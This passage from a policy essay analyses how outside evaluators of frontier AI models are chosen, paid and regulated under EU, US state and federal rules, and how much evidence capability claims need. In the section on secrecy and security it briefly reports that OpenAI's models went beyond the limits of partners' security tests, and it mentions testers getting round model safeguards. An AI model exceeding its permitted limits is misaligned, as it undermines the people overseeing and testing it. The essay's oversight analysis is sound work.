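Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

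The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

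Studies using newer data have found similar results. Jiang and colleagues cite two on mortgage-backed securities. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) takes the opposite view, that charging borrowers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor the ratings. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the ratings put securities in roughly the right order, but an agency could do that while rating every security too generously, so it does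 not rule out the bias that Jiang and colleagues found. Their comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate either, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

### How far this applies to AI

None of these numbers is a good estimate for AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where the usual fee did not cover the cost of measuring, and many made up readings. Nothing suggests that METR or AISI does anything similar. Drug trials are a closer comparison, because skilled people run them carefully and sponsors can influence the outcome without anyone falsifying data. AI developers also often influence which questions outsiders study and what they may publish. Checking whether a test followed good procedure would miss that influence, much as the standard checks on drug trials did.

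Spot checks are harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat's colleges could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, and both sides agreed on the legal limit. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model, which usually only the developer can supply, and a different score may reflect different elicitation rather than a false report. Epoch AI's test of o3 was a kind of spot check, but OpenAI had changed the model by then. Maintainers come closest to doing routine spot checks, because they see many of the bug reports that Anthropic's reviewing firms have already judged valid.

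Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified people. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy had thousands of auditors. But only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and learning a developer's systems takes time. In a newer summary of the Italian results, Vannutelli reports that the benefits grew with the auditors' expertise, so randomly replacing a knowledgeable auditor with a less expert one could offset some of the benefit of greater independence. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business.

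The evidence that choosing the auditor matters is stronger than the evidence that the fee matters by itself. In the laboratory, auditors whom the company paid but did not choose were no more lenient than the rest. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money therefore still faces some pressure, because the developer decides who gets access. The Italian reform had the largest effect where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. METR is in a similar position because it plans to repeat its reviews of companies' internal models, and each company can decline to take part next time. Unlike a municipal auditor, though, METR depends on donors and readers who may value its criticism.

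## Which evidence should count in policy

Governments have begun to write outside evaluation into their rules, but most of these rules let the developer choose the evaluator, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. They also focus much more on claims that a model is safe than on claims that it is unusually powerful.

### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has the most explicit requirement for outside evaluation. Companies that sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer picks the evaluators, who must have relevant expertise, protect the information they receive and keep commercial secrets.

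The code lets a developer skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

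The first exception depends on the developer's own comparison of the two models, so an unchecked claim of safety can remove the need for a check. A model as far ahead of its predecessor as Mythos Preview should not qualify. The second exception may be used more often, because few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. A developer that offered evaluators little time or poor access might attract none, and could then use that failure to claim the exception.

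Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, including any reports from outside evaluators. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act itself is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying misleading information.

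California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require outside evaluation. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it can comply by stating that none did. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar rules from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

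These fines are small compared with what a false claim might be worth. Anthropic's value at its offering price was about $1.1 trillion, so a statement that raised it by 0.01% would have been worth $110 million to shareholders, or 110 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Investors' lawsuits over a false filing could cost a company far more than these fines.

Neither state law would usually cover an inflated benchmark score or bug count, because it is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The laws might cover an exaggerated warning that a model could cause a catastrophe, though legislators were presumably more worried about developers that understate the danger.

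### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page document. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

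The external auditor examines the company's controls. A favourable report could support a claim that Anthropic monitors its models properly, but it would do little to show whether Mythos Preview can break into a bank's computer systems.

Nothing forces the companies to keep their promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

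The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board could therefore hold its review on time before the auditor had reported anything.

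The administration also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports a 2 June executive order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework. While the criteria stay secret, outsiders cannot estimate how often a worse model would also pass the review, so they cannot judge how much evidence a pass provides.

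### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July 2026 version. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly independent audit of whether it complied with its own safety framework, and would have to publish the report with confidential parts removed. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10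 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an IVO, which could see unredacted records at any time.

An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill would ban material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports and fine developers up to $1 million per day for each of their own violations, so a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

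The developer would still choose among the licensed IVOs, and could prefer a lenient one. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. That helps only if someone discovers the problem. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power to strike off dishonest auditors. The July version of the bill does require a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

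That version would also have stopped states from imposing new rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill also uses independent verification organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that could not support its safety claim would be unable to release the model, which might matter more to it than a fine. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the administration already does.

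Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers could not choose a friendly tester and would face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But government testers have their own pressures, such as a wish to see American companies do well.

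Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary of Commerce would have emergency powers almost immediately. Until the rest of the Act took effect, the Secretary could halt a model but would have to find the evidence elsewhere. That delay is more than twice the lead that Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview had over the earlier trend in exploiting flaws.

| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the verifier | What the public sees | Consequence of a false claim |
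|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The developer | A summary, where needed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | A risk summary and the extent of outside involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | The developer | No set requirement; reports go to the board | No announced penalty |
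| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, from a licensed list for the largest companies | A redacted audit report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| MONITOR Act | Uses independent verification organisations | Whether a model has approval to be released | Approval depends on the evaluation |
| SAFE AI Act | The government tests directly | More than now, but details are still open | Civil penalties |

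### Who counts as independent

Avani Desai (2026), who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet this commitment, one with a thorough investigation and the other with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Customers might read the second report as approval of the whole system.

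Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain business if governments required accreditation. But anyone can confirm the gap by reading the Accord. The gap has already mattered. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord, while Apollo, one of the assessors, considered the terms too weak for a credible evaluation, and the Accord has no definition that settles which of them is right.

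Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work. These requirements would exclude the worst cases, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable of several qualified firms, and the article does not propose taking that choice away.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, grades audits using four AI Assurance Levels. AVERI, the institute that judged the answers in the Gemini pilot, led the work. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, covers a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-2, the auditor also looks more deeply into the company and its non-public information. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting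 point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Resistance to deception can matter a great deal, even if few companies deceive anyone. Suppose an auditor approves 90% of true claims, 5% of honest mistakes, and 90% of false claims backed by doctored evidence. If one false claim in five comes with doctored evidence, the auditor approves 22% of all false claims, and its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 4. A second auditor, identical except that it approves only 10% of false claims backed by doctored evidence, would approve 6% of all false claims, for a ratio of 15. If a claim initially has a 20% chance of being true, the first auditor's approval raises that to 51% and the second's to 79%.

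The assurance levels describe how closely an auditor looks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, instead distinguishes third-party assessments by what the assessor does. An assessor may confirm a developer's work, for example by checking its data and calculations, or test the same claim by other methods.

Confirmation resembles reproduction in science and catches errors in calculation or reporting. It can miss a mistake in the design, because the outsider uses the same design. For example, recounting the answers to Anthropic's staff survey would not have exposed the flaw in its central question. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 are closer to the Forum's second category.

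A rule that requires only "external assessment" allows either confirmation or a test by another method. Confirmation is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets, so developers have a reason to prefer it. It is often enough for a claim about a count, such as how many findings a firm has judged valid. For a claim about what a model can or cannot do, a rule should require at least one test by another method.

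### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have serious reasons to resist some of these demands. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing requirements in an early draft of federal legislation.

A developer's secrets are valuable and easy to copy. If an auditor leaked a model's parameters, no court could ensure that every copy was deleted. Even a description of how a company trained its model could save a competitor months of work. Each person given access is another possible source of a leak, and a small nonprofit may have weaker computer security than the company it is assessing.

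Publication can also help attackers, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a system, or how testers got round the model's safeguards, is partly a set of instructions. Outside testing carries risks too, as OpenAI found when its models went beyond the limits of security tests run by two partners.

Delay hurts developers in a fast-moving market. A test lasting 20 business days, or four weeks, would use up about an eighth of a seven-month lead over competitors. Delay may also hurt the public. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders cannot use it until it is released, while attackers may be getting similar models elsewhere.

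Rules can address much of this case while keeping outside checks. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the verifier would see unredacted records and the public would see a redacted report. Testers can also start before a model is finished. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview let defenders use the model while AISI was still testing it, so a government could have required a test before general release without keeping the model from everyone in the meantime.

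None of these reasons justifies withholding basic facts about the evaluation. An attacker learns almost nothing from the names of the evaluators, who paid them, how many tests they ran, which version they tested or whether any of them disagreed with the developer. Rules on disclosure should start with these facts, because they can change a favourable report's likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.5, as in the example of ten evaluators and one published report.

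### How sure a government needs to be

No audit will make a capability claim certain, and a government may have to decide whether to act before the audit is over. How much evidence it needs depends on how harmful each of its two possible mistakes would be. Let C be the harm from acting when the claim is false, L the harm from failing to act when the claim is true, and p the probability that the claim is true.

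If the government acts, its expected cost from a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × L. It should act when the second is larger, which happens when:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a developer claims that its model can break into the kind of network hospitals use. A health ministry expects attacks to cost $20 million if the claim is true and the ministry does nothing. It is considering three precautions, each of which would prevent the whole loss: updating software sooner for $1 million, hiring security staff and isolating some systems for $10 million, or replacing old equipment for $19 million.

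For the updates, C is $1 million. L is $19 million, because failing to act means a $20 million loss but saves the $1 million. The threshold is therefore 1/20, or 5%. The thresholds for the other two precautions are 50% and 95%.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Developer's claim alone (20%) | One endorsement (27%) | One outside test passed (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | Act | Act | Act |
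| $10 million | 50% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| $19 million | 95% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The ministry can order the updates based on the developer's claim alone, since even a claim that is probably false meets a 5% probability threshold. The endorsement doesn't change any of the three decisions. The outside test affects the decision on the $10 million precaution, and would still do so if the evaluators had a small token budget and a pass raised confidence in the claim to only 60%.

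The ministry needs odds of 19 to 1 for the $19 million precaution. It starts from odds of 0.25, so its evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio above 76. Two independent tests with a ratio of 9 each would give 81, which is just enough. But two tests of the same model, under similar access agreements and with the same tools, are likely to share some mistakes. If the second test adds a ratio of only 3, belief reaches only 87%. A different kind of evidence can then raise belief more than a third similar test would. For example, if maintainers confirmed flaws that the model had found in real hospital software, and this evidence had a ratio of 5, belief would reach 97%.

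Ten endorsements would not be enough for this precaution even if they were completely independent, because they would raise belief to just over 93%.

### Whether to wait for a test

We can use the same figures to work out how much a test is worth. Suppose the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Without it, a ministry considering the $10 million precaution would do nothing and face a 20% chance of losing $10 million, so its expected cost from mistakes would be $2 million. With the test, it would act needlessly 8% of the time and wrongly fail to act 2% of the time, which would reduce the expected cost to $1 million. The ministry should therefore pay up to $1 million for the test.

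For the $1 million precaution, the test is worth about $340,000. The ministry would act without the test, but a failed result would lower the ministry's belief to 3%, below the threshold, and save it the cost of the updates. For the $19 million precaution, a single test is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision. It is useful only when combined with other evidence.

These values assume that waiting does no harm. If attacks might begin during a four-week test, the ministry can take the cheap precaution at once and decide on the others after the test. The July version of FRONTIER has a similar structure. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order against a model on a preliminary determination, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing.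 The 45-day period includes about 32 business days, enough for a 20-day outside test if the evaluators were ready to start.

The formula is harder to use when the possible harm is enormous. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1%, and almost any warning from a competent developer would justify the precaution. That may be right for a cheap measure. Acting on so little evidence becomes dangerous when the measure also rewards the company that gave the warning, for example by restricting a competitor's models. Companies would then have a reason to issue more false warnings, and each warning would be weaker evidence. Faster patching rewards a developer much less, so a government can more safely order it on weak evidence.

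Choosing values for C and L is also a political judgement. A company that loses sales, a hospital that fears an attack and a researcher who needs the model will choose different ones. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but if people write down the values they chose, they can see whether they disagree about the evidence or about C and L.

### The right claim for the decision

The formula must use the probability of the claim that the decision depends on. A government can be 99% sure that a model found a flaw in OpenBSD and still have little idea whether other models would have found it.

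| Decision | What has to be true | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a program | The flaw exists | Confirmation by the maintainer |
| Fund more people to fix flaws | The model finds serious flaws in large numbers | An outside count, with a random sample of findings |
| Restrict one model but not others | It is well ahead of the alternatives | Outside tests of several models with equal budgets and effort |
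| Let a company rely on a model without supervision | It works reliably with no human help | New tests with complete records, including failures |
| Remove a safeguard | The model cannot cause the harm, or other protections are enough | Tests with deep access by people trying hard to succeed |

FRONTIER's July definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". To apply this part of the definition, a regulator would need to compare the model's help with what people could already do using other models and public information. Endorsements of one product rarely provide that comparison, and a developer's test of its own older model provides only part of it.

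### Claims of danger and claims of safety

Suppose the developer now tells the health ministry that its model *cannot* break into hospital networks, and the ministry is considering cancelling the $1 million updates. It should cancel them only if the probability of danger is below 5%, so it must be more than 95% sure that the developer is right, whereas 5% confidence in the claim of danger was enough to justify the updates. The thresholds are reversed for the $19 million precaution, so 5% confidence in safety would be enough to reject it. In most decisions about catastrophic risks, claims of safety need stronger evidence than claims of danger because the harm is usually much larger than the cost of the precaution.

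Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are also harder to prove, since a model may fail a test only because it was poorly elicited. In the earlier example, when the model failed a test with a large token budget, the probability of danger fell from 20% to 3%, and the ministry could cancel the updates. With a small budget, it fell only to 10%, and the ministry should go ahead with them. A weak test can therefore be enough to support a warning but not reassurance.

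Rare successes make it harder to show that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to rule out a 1% success rate at the 95% confidence level, and even then only for their own prompts and tools. An attacker with enough money could make thousands of attempts. A developer that wants credit for a claim of safety should therefore give evaluators more access than they would need to confirm that a model has a capability, including versions without safeguards, the chance to train the model further, and enough time to use both.
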